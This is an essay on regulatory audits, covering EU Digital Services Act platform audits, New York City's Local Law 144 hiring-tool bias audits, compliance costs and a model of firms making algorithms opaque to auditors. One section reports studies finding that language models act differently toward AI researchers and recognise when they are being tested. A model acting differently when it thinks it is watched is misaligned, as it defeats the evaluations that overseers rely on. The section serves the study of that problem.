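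The first audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) did not show that the platforms' recommender systems were harmless. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) uses EY's first audit of YouTube as its main example. EY stated that it gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect documentation and code to check that YouTube had correctly described the main factors in its recommendations, but a platform can describe its algorithm accurately and still recommend harmful videos to teenagers.

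The auditors were also reluctant to say what the law requires. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not provide legal interpretations. Where the Act uses a vague word, EY often quoted Meta's own definition. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook starts with a 24-hour block at seven infringements in a year. An auditor can check that Facebook applies this rule consistently, but that check is of little use if the threshold is too high.

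Illinois auditors will have a similar problem, but for a different reason, since Illinois lets each developer write its own framework. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act itself, so Holznagel argues that they must interpret the Act. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as judges do, but their disagreements would at least show the Commission where the law needs clarifying.

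Comparisons between years also need care. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share in the second, with the same auditor. In the second round, the auditor gave one opinion on each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

### When the auditor gives no opinion

KPMG found that 9 of the 19 services in the first round received several disclaimers of opinion. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on protecting minors and assessing systemic risks. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks in 17 to 18 per cent of cases. The shares of positive and negative opinions above exclude these cases.

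Auditors occasionally declined to give an opinion because they lacked evidence from the company, as with the online shop Zalando. More often, they declined because the Commission was already investigating the service. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised this in many such cases, on the grounds that the Commission might have important evidence that the auditor had not seen.

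The Commission may know more than an auditor about an obligation it is investigating. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but the auditor could still report what it found and mention this limit. Holznagel sees nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip obligations under investigation, and Albert suspects that they fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. These omissions make the reports least informative about the duties that the Commission already suspects a company of breaching.

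An auditor can assess a matter that the Commission is already investigating. The consulting firm FTI did so in its first audit of X, giving negative opinions on X's risk management, which the Commission had been investigating since December 2023. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X said it had separately assessed risks from its use of data, but failed to produce the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. FTI expected X to consider whether this policy created risks as well as reducing them, but X had not.

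X refused to carry out the recommendations. In its implementation report, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which also belonged to the European Contact Group and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

FTI's report on X was 350 pages long. The second one, published as X (2025), has 86 pages and contains no negative opinion on any single obligation, although BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. X's duty to answer its auditor had produced a written refusal, and nobody had made it do more. (The switch also illustrates the risk of capture when companies choose their own auditors.)

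### From audit findings to fines

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, while its investigation of X's risk management was still open. Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, though audits can form part of the background.

AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, is an even clearer case. The Commission opened its investigation in March 2024 (Black Belt News Network, *China's AliExpress risks fine for breaching EU illegal product rules*), about nine months before the first audit reports came out. KPMG, the first auditor, then declined to give an opinion on how AliExpress assessed and reduced systemic risks. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company €550 million for failing in the same two duties. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*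 (2026) does not mention the audits. The Commission also ordered AliExpress to submit a plan for fixing the breaches by 20 October (PPC Land, 2026).

According to Corder (2026), the AliExpress fine was the largest under the Act so far and came a few months after a €200 million fine for Temu, another Chinese marketplace. Temu had not published its first audit report by December 2025, when it was due.

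None of these three fines can be traced publicly to an auditor's finding. By January 2026, KPMG counted 58 requests for information from the Commission, which had led to 15 investigations. One had ended in a fine and two in binding commitments. The Commission does read audit reports and may have used them in choosing what to ask. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Commission and national regulators went through the published assessments and audits to identify the most common risks. But outsiders can't tell whether a negative opinion makes an investigation more likely.

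The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but an auditor cannot order a company to do anything.

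### The two laws compared

| | Illinois | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | The Act's obligations, though auditors often use the company's definitions |
| Form of the opinion | Whether the developer "substantially complied", with material deviations | One of four conclusions on each obligation |
| Public copy | Redacted, within 30 days | Redacted, within three months |
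| Regulator's copy | Redacted | Complete |
| Reply to recommendations | Not required | Required within a month |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |

The EU's rules are stronger on nearly every point except the speed of publication. Illinois has an advantage, though, because a developer's framework can contain specific promises that an auditor can check. If a framework names a test and a passing score, an auditor can tell whether the test took place without having to interpret a phrase like "systemic risk".

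The EU's experience with child safety suggests that a regulator can make a vague duty easier to audit by publishing guidelines. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own practices with these guidelines, which they had not done the year before. Illinois could similarly publish model thresholds for frameworks, though the Act doesn't require developers to adopt any.

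### Does publication work without an enforcer?

Some people expect publication to discipline companies even if no regulator acts. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising the firm's audits, warns companies that customers, competitors and the media will see any non-compliance. A developer could lose a contract or worry its insurer after a bad report, so managers may fix a fault before the auditor arrives.

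The fall in negative opinions from 11 to 6 per cent fits this argument. Negative opinions on deceptive design, for example, fell from about 26 to 5 per cent. But the companies faced large fines over the same period, so publicity may not be the cause. Some of the improvement may come from better paperwork, and some comes from X's change of auditor.

One clear benefit of publishing the audit reports is that outsiders can now check the companies' own standards. Without the reports, people would not know that Facebook sets its threshold at seven infringements. Campaigners can argue for a lower number, and the Commission can compare Facebook's threshold with other platforms' rules.

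But few customers will read hundreds of pages of audit findings, and those who do may have no alternative service to switch to. X and Pornhub published reports containing serious criticism and declined to act on it. Outside groups are also disappointed with the companies' risk assessments, which appear alongside the audits. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concludes that the assessments in their current form are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress between the first two published sets of assessments in how platforms handle risks to elections and public debate.

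In the Gujarat experiment, the plants that cut their pollution most were those with the most to fear from the regulator, so the threat of a penalty probably mattered more than embarrassment.

Even when a public body can enforce the law, it may act slowly or not at all. The Commission took two years to fine X and 28 months to fine AliExpress. Albert describes it as cautious about systemic risks, partly because it expects a backlash from American technology companies and the Trump administration. In Illinois, a single elected official decides whether to sue. If that official does nothing, only the published report remains, though it may still help journalists, investors, or someone with a claim under another law.

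Publication and enforcement would work better together if the regulator had to respond in public. The Commission could state within, say, six months of each negative opinion whether it agreed with the auditor and what it planned to do. It would then have answered FTI's findings about X before X's next audit. Illinois would have to let its Attorney General read the whole report before it could require the same kind of response.

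## How companies can satisfy an audit rule without real scrutiny

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission names each company that needs an audit, whereas New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, lets employers decide whether it applies to them. This makes it easy for an employer to meet the letter of the audit requirement while avoiding the scrutiny that legislators intended. Since the law took effect in July 2023, several groups have examined what employers published and how the city responded.

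### The bias audit and its impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool.

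The compulsory part of the audit is a short calculation. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate to get the impact ratio. If the tool sends 100 of 200 male applicants and 60 of 150 female applicants to interview, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group scored above the median.

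Federal guidelines in the United States generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this figure could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking other laws against discrimination.

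### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in late 2023. The students searched as a keen job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

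The researchers could not call this widespread law-breaking, though it looks like it, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers. Suppose two employers rent the same software for scoring CVs. One gives the score a weight of 40 per cent and two other criteria 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one. A candidate can't tell from the employers' websites which of them needs an audit.

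An employer with no published audit might therefore not use such a tool, might use one in a way the law doesn't cover, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer broke the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to emails sent for the study, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Many may have been right, but nobody outside could check. Without knowing how many employers the law covered, the researchers couldn't calculate the compliance rate.

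The published results also looked suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, if not most, would fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Another employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

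Employers have a financial motive to keep a bad audit private. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the city can impose it only if it notices the violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected candidates win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, covers all 116 audits the researchers could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That is closer to the earlier figure of 9 low ratios in 386 than it seems, because a full audit has 23 ratios, counting the sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and their combinations. If low ratios fall independently at the earlier rate, about 42 per cent of full audits would contain at least one. So some employers do publish unfavourable numbers, but the researchers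 found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

### What the city did to enforce the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had seen few complaints. Mayuga described the department's method as an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

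The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work up to that month and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and that 75 per cent of them never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer instead, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

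The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. The department had not looked for violations among the far larger number of companies that had published nothing.

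The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under a law that lets employers decide whether they are covered, it could hardly have seen any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

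Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and whose department has more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is not yet clear whether any of this has led to a case under Local Law 144. More investigators would help, but to show that a score needed an audit, they would still have to establish how much weight the employer gives it.

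### Choices that weaken an audit

An employer that accepts that the audit rule applies to it can still end up with an audit that reveals little. The published documents include examples of most of the ways this can happen, but they rarely show whether anyone intended it.

Companies can narrow an audit's scope, since the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This exclusion makes statistical sense because a single selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. In the city's worked example of a tool that selects candidates, the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of 17, and one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But Wright and colleagues found that auditors omitted a fifth of all ratios under this exclusion, mostly for indigenous groups, so these candidates get the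 least information under the law. Another audit, for the company Lendlease, had no ratios for race or ethnicity.

The choice of data can also make an audit nearly meaningless. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records, which could legitimately explain why Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits that different employers had posted. But a candidate can't tell from a pooled audit what results the tool produced at a particular employer. An employer without enough records may use test data instead. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit couldn't show how the tool treats real people.

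Most audits also lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and the sex of 50 more applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 / 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.60. On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share would be 28 per cent. Employers can't force applicants to state their race, so the missing data isn't necessarily their fault.

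The choice of metric matters just as much. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The official ratio is 48 / 52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 6 / 14, or 0.43. For a scoring tool, the rules require only the first ratio.

Auditors also differed over which group to compare the others with. The rules require comparison with the group that has the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of audits contained one that did. If three groups have selection rates of 60, 50 and 45 per cent, the third group's ratio is 0.75 against the first but 0.90 against the second. Gerchick and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to different readings of the rules.

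Companies can also weaken an audit by choosing which period its data covers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an audit may leave out particular periods as long as the employer discloses this. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits they replaced. An annual audit can't detect a change in the tool if it reuses last year's applicant data.

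Employers choose and pay their auditors under Local Law 144, so they may be tempted to shop for a lenient one, though there is no documented case of this. Nearly all the employers with audits from two years used the same auditor both times. That is only weak evidence against shopping, because employers could have compared auditors before their first audit, and those that liked the result had no reason to switch. The closest documented case is under the Digital Services Act, where X changed auditors after a critical report from FTI, though X's motive is unknown.

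Finally, a company can present a narrow finding as general approval. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Even a complete audit with perfect ratios would not show whether the tool discriminates by age or disability, since the law covers neither.

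### When audits become rituals

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can reassure people without producing much knowledge. He was writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors often found it easier to check an organisation's internal controls than the quality of its work. Some organisations responded by setting up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carried on as before.

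In 2022, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied a similar criticism to AI, warning of "audit-washing", in which an inadequate audit makes a harmful system look acceptable. Such an audit may be worse than none, because people stop worrying about the system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed regime could protect AI companies more than the public. It gives Local Law 144 as an example of a law whose scope seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour.

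A weak audit may also help a company in court. A Connecticut law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits but lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). This gives employers a reason to test their tools, but also to prefer tests that the tools will pass. The law's effect will depend largely on whether judges examine the quality of the testing.

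Local Law 144 doesn't quite fit Power's account, because its auditors measure outcomes, not internal controls. Its audits are ritualistic in a different way, because the law attaches the same consequence to an impact ratio of 0.33 as to a ratio of 1. Even a perfect audit wouldn't require an employer to change anything.

But the Gujarat experiment showed that audits don't have to become rituals. Even in New York, Wright and colleagues think the law's most promising effect is that it makes employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Whether this helped candidates is unknown, because nobody publishes impact ratios for human recruiters.

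### Models that respond to who is asking

The loan model returns 53 per cent for the same file whether a customer or an auditor submits it. A language model may answer the two differently, because it responds to everything in a conversation, including signs of who it is talking to. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) named this ability "interlocutor awareness". An audit can therefore mislead even if the company has been honest.

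In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, from ordinary Americans to well-known AI researchers. With the well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. The shifts were larger for some individuals. With one researcher who works on Claude's character, it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

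The team then tested 24 models from several developers, and 22 reported lower confidence to that researcher than to ordinary users. The models' written reasoning was little help in spotting this. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity, or the possibility of a test, in fewer than 3 per cent of cases, although some older models had done so often. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

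The people who test a model before release are often AI researchers, and the customers in their scenarios are often invented. If the model is more careful with researchers or invented customers than with the public, the test results will look better than its ordinary behaviour. A cryptographic proof that the tested and deployed models match doesn't help, because the same model is behaving differently in the two settings.

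The effects so far are small. A shift of one or two points would not overturn many test results, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tried. They think it unlikely that any company trained its models to do this. But a more capable model could make the same distinction and act on it more strongly. Models also show signs of recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated assessment. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called this an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

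### Making the rules harder to game

The most useful change to Local Law 144 would be to stop letting employers decide whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Both employers that rent the same CV software would then need an audit. The law would also cover some harmless tools, whose owners would have to pay for audits of little value. Connecticut's new law is narrower, covering a tool only if its output is a "substantial factor" in the decision.

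Even with a better definition, the city would need a list to know which employers use a tool. Anyone could see that Temu's audit report was overdue, because Temu was on the European Commission's list. Vendors of hiring software know who their customers are and could supply a list, but New York City has no authority over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or federal law would probably have to require it. Some employers also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place.

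Another proposal is to let the auditor set the scope, so that a company can't exclude the period or group that would embarrass it. This would help when an employer wants a narrow audit and the auditor doesn't. It would not have helped much under the Digital Services Act, where the accounting firms themselves declined to give opinions on recommender systems. Auditors who fear liability or want to be hired again may choose a narrow scope unprompted. The regulator would guard against this by setting a minimum scope.

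Unannounced checks have worked well on organisations. The Comptroller's staff discovered the misrouted complaints by making test calls, and surprise visits kept Gujarat's auditors honest. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors should likewise "find a way to sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". They could read a random selection of real conversations, if they can protect users' privacy. Steinhardt objected that such sampling doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Like testing, it can also miss rare ones. It may be most useful for checking the tests themselves, because if a model behaves differently in real conversations, its test results can't be relied on.

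Operating logs could settle many arguments about coverage. If an employer says its tool's score is only one factor among several, but the logs show that recruiters interviewed 98 of the 100 highest-scoring candidates and nobody else, the employer would have trouble defending its claim. Logs would also show whether an audit left out part of the year. However, Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to keep logs, and there seems to be no published case of anyone using them to check a bias audit.

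People inside the company may know the answer without any logs. A recruiter can say whether anyone reads the lowest-ranked applications, which no candidate could find out. Local Law 144 does not protect employees who report a violation, though other laws may protect some of them. Newer AI laws in California and Illinois do include protections for employees who report violations. There is no evidence yet on how well these work for AI audits, and they help only if an employee knows that the law required an audit.

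## What documentation and audits cost, and who pays

Rules that cover more tools and require more logs are harder to game, but they cost more. The company usually pays first and then tries to pass the cost on to its customers. Cost estimates for one high-risk system in the EU range from about €10,000 to €400,000, and both figures come from work the European Commission wrote or paid for. Most of the difference depends on what the company already does before the law applies.

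### Five kinds of cost

The most detailed figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission before it proposed the AI Act. The study estimates the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures and checks a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its products. The AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one. The figures below are for a company with 100 employees, one AI product and no quality management system yet.

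| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Setting up procedures and records | €124,900 to €224,900, once |
| Keeping them current | €62,400 a year |
| Staff time during an audit | None |
| Outside auditors' fees | €68,100 to €105,150 at the start, then €9,000 a year |
| Delay | None |

After the first year, the employee who keeps the records current costs about seven times as much as the auditor. The study assumes a wage of €32 an hour, which most experts at one of its workshops thought too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the employee would cost €124,800 a year. The estimates also exclude external legal advice. They are based largely on the experience of one specialist in medical software at Philips, though six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey thought them the most realistic available.

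The yearly fee of €9,000 pays for two people to visit for two days. They could check that the company follows its own procedures, but they could hardly test months of loan decisions for unfair treatment of immigrants. That kind of audit would cost more. But the AI Act lets the lender assess its own loan model, so it could avoid outside fees.

Staff time could easily cost more than the auditor's fee. If ten employees each spend two weeks finding files and answering questions, their time costs €24,000 even at €32 an hour.

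Delay can cost a company money when it needs approval before it can release a product. If a new model would save the lender €50,000 a month, waiting three months for an assessor would cost €150,000, more than the assessor's fees. Renda and colleagues acknowledge this cost but don't estimate it. Yearly audits of systems already in use, as in Illinois or under the Digital Services Act, needn't delay a release.

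There seem to be no reliable public figures for what online platforms pay for their audits or what New York employers pay for bias audits. Both kinds of audit have existed for at least two years, so regulators could collect data on the fees.

### The dispute over the estimates

Renda and colleagues also estimated the cost of meeting the main technical requirements for an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. The total was €29,277, or about 17 per cent of the development cost. Record-keeping accounted for only €4,390. The largest item, at €10,733, was making the system accurate and robust, and a careful company would do much of that work anyway. The researchers expected costs to be about 36 per cent lower by 2025, after allowing for such work and for companies getting better at compliance.

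These numbers soon became part of a political argument. Ben Mueller wrote *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed law. He estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and would cost a typical small or medium-sized company using a high-risk system up to €400,000.

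CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17 per cent to all investment in AI, although the study assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. CEPS also said he had ignored what companies already do. The study's yearly estimates for the EU add up to about €2.4 billion for 2021 to 2025, or €4.4 billion with outside assessments.

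The €400,000 figure has more support. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the highest set-up cost, about €330,000, to the yearly €71,400. Adding the two is reasonable for the first year, and the study gives a maximum of €401,450 for a company of 100 people starting from nothing. But the total isn't the typical cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to count the cost of quality management systems at all, because most companies that make AI systems already have one.

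The Commission's defenders also overstated their case. Tech Monitor quoted the argument that companies with an existing system would face no additional costs. According to the study, such a company would pay an estimated €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade its system and get one product assessed, and small firms are less likely to have a system.

The figure grew as politicians repeated it. Voss (2022), a paper from the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, changed "up to" €400,000 to "at least" €400,000. It calculated that this would cut profit by 40 per cent at an average smaller company with a turnover of €10 million and a 10 per cent margin. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to one year at the top of the range. In later years, the study's €71,400 would take about 7 per cent of the same profit.

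After four years of debate, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still found "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It repeats the Commission's original estimate of at most around €10,000 for companies that follow standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying some systems. In a survey of 44 companies preparing for the Act, a fifth of those who answered expected their compliance costs to be at least 80 per cent higher without harmonised standards, most of which are still missing.

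The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), published with its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, promised savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers a package that also changes rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of AI documentation. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

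Even when the AI Act applies in full, surveys may not establish what compliance costs. Renda and colleagues collected estimates of what European data protection law had cost smaller companies. In one survey, 74 per cent had spent more than $100,000, while in another, of firms in Dublin, nine in ten had spent €5,000.

### Do audit rules favour large companies?

Suppose records and audits cost every lender €300,000 a year. A lender that makes 20,000 decisions a year pays €15 for each, and one that makes 5 million pays €0.06. The large lender probably has more models and more staff to interview, so its bill may be higher. But even if it pays ten times as much, its cost per decision is €0.60.

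Whether a company can afford €15 per decision depends on what it earns from each one. If the small lender approves half its applicants, it has to recover €30 from each loan. A €10,000 loan that earns 3 per cent after other costs brings in €300 in its first year, so the lender loses a tenth of that. A firm that charges employers €5 to screen a CV couldn't cover the €15.

The study's figures also show higher costs per employee for smaller companies. A company with 100 employees and no quality management system would pay roughly €2,600 to €4,000 per employee in the first year, while one with 50 employees would pay €4,300 to €6,400. Some companies told the researchers that they might avoid high-risk products. This would reduce total compliance spending, but customers would lose products they might have wanted, and no estimate includes that loss.

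The fixed costs of audit rules therefore do favour large companies. How much this matters depends on how the rules are designed, and there are at least three ways to reduce the burden.

Legislators can exempt small companies. Illinois requires audits only of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1 per cent of revenue. Exempting small companies makes sense if the greatest danger comes from models that only rich companies can train, but it makes less sense for loans, because an applicant refused unfairly by a small lender is no better off than one refused by a large bank.

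Companies can also share the work. If a software firm spends €300,000 on documenting and auditing a model it sells to 50 small lenders, each lender's share is €6,000, or €0.30 per decision at 20,000 decisions a year. Participants in the study's workshops suggested shared platforms for small firms and said Singapore subsidises such firms' testing. But the shared documentation won't show where each lender sets its cut-off. Renda and colleagues also found it unclear how an assessor should judge a model that a lender has retrained on its own data.

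The EU's simplified technical file for smaller companies will probably save them only a small share of their initial costs. In the study, documenting the product accounts for €10,000 to €30,000 of an initial total of €193,000 to €330,050, less than a tenth. Simplifying the quality management system could save more, and the Commission proposed extending that option from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. An examiner still needs the inputs and model version for each decision, so it would be better to shorten the written descriptions than the logs.

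The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a submission from a lobby group for AI start-ups, complains that companies have to document and assess the same thing under several laws. Legislators could remove this cost without weakening scrutiny. For example, a July draft of California's SB 813 would have allowed companies to reuse an audit done for a substantially similar requirement.

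### When audits encourage companies to hide

A company may respond to audits by changing how well it understands its own system. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) models this choice mathematically. The paper defines explainability as how easily the company's managers or a regulator can identify misconduct by an algorithm. This is a property of the whole system rather than an explanation given to one applicant.

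In their model, a company's algorithm may harm the public without the company intending it. The company chooses how explainable to make the algorithm, x, and how hard to work on compliance, which determines the probability p that there is no misconduct. The regulator audits with probability m, and an audit detects existing misconduct with probability η(x). If it does, the company pays a fine F. The company tries to minimise

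C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it naturally is. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of compliance work, which falls as explainability rises because engineers can find faults more easily in a system they understand. The last term is the expected fine. The regulator chooses m by weighing the cost of more audits against the harm they would prevent.

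In a hypothetical example, a lender's model has a 10 per cent chance of misconduct, the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of auditing it, and the fine is €1 million. An audit of the opaque model would detect misconduct 30 per cent of the time. For €4,000, the lender can make the model easier to understand, which halves its compliance costs.

| | Opaque model | Clearer model, detection still 30% | Clearer model, detection 80% |
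|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model clearer | €0 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Compliance work | €20,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Expected fine | €6,000 | €6,000 | €16,000 |
| Total | €26,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 |

The lender saves €6,000 by investing in a clearer AI system if the clarity helps only the lender, but it does better to leave the system opaque if the clarity also helps the auditor. In the full model, the company can also change its compliance effort and the regulator can change how often it audits, but clarity still has these two opposing effects.

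Lambin and Raizonville prove that audits always lead a company to invest in explainability when explainability doesn't affect the auditor's chance of success. When explainability strongly improves that chance and does little to reduce compliance costs, the company may deliberately make its algorithm harder to understand, and audits can then do more harm than good. If the auditor has no chance of detecting misconduct in the original algorithm, the company invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

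Requiring companies to disclose how explainable their systems are can either encourage or discourage them from making those systems explainable. A regulator may assume that a company with an explainable system is probably compliant and audit it less, which rewards the company. But the regulator may instead audit that company more because the audit is more likely to succeed, which Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism". Disclosure can discourage explainability when fines are small and explainability helps the auditor much more than it helps the company. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that a regulator should commit to not targeting explainable systems, or set a minimum level of explainability.

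Lambin and Raizonville derived their results mathematically and didn't test them on real companies. They also assume that an audit never finds misconduct where there is none. For loan models, the favourable case seems more likely, because an auditor can compare refusals across groups without understanding the model. The worry applies more strongly to records. A company that expects auditors to use its records against it has a reason to keep few, unless the law sets a minimum, as the AI Act does. Lambin and Raizonville add that companies would have a much stronger reason to understand their systems if they had to prove their innocence.

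### The shortage of auditors

Nobody seems to have counted the firms able to audit AI systems. Three accounting firms did nearly all the first audits under the Digital Services Act, which suggests the market for large audits is narrow. California's register will provide a partial count, but registration doesn't become compulsory until 2029, a year after the audit duty begins in Illinois.

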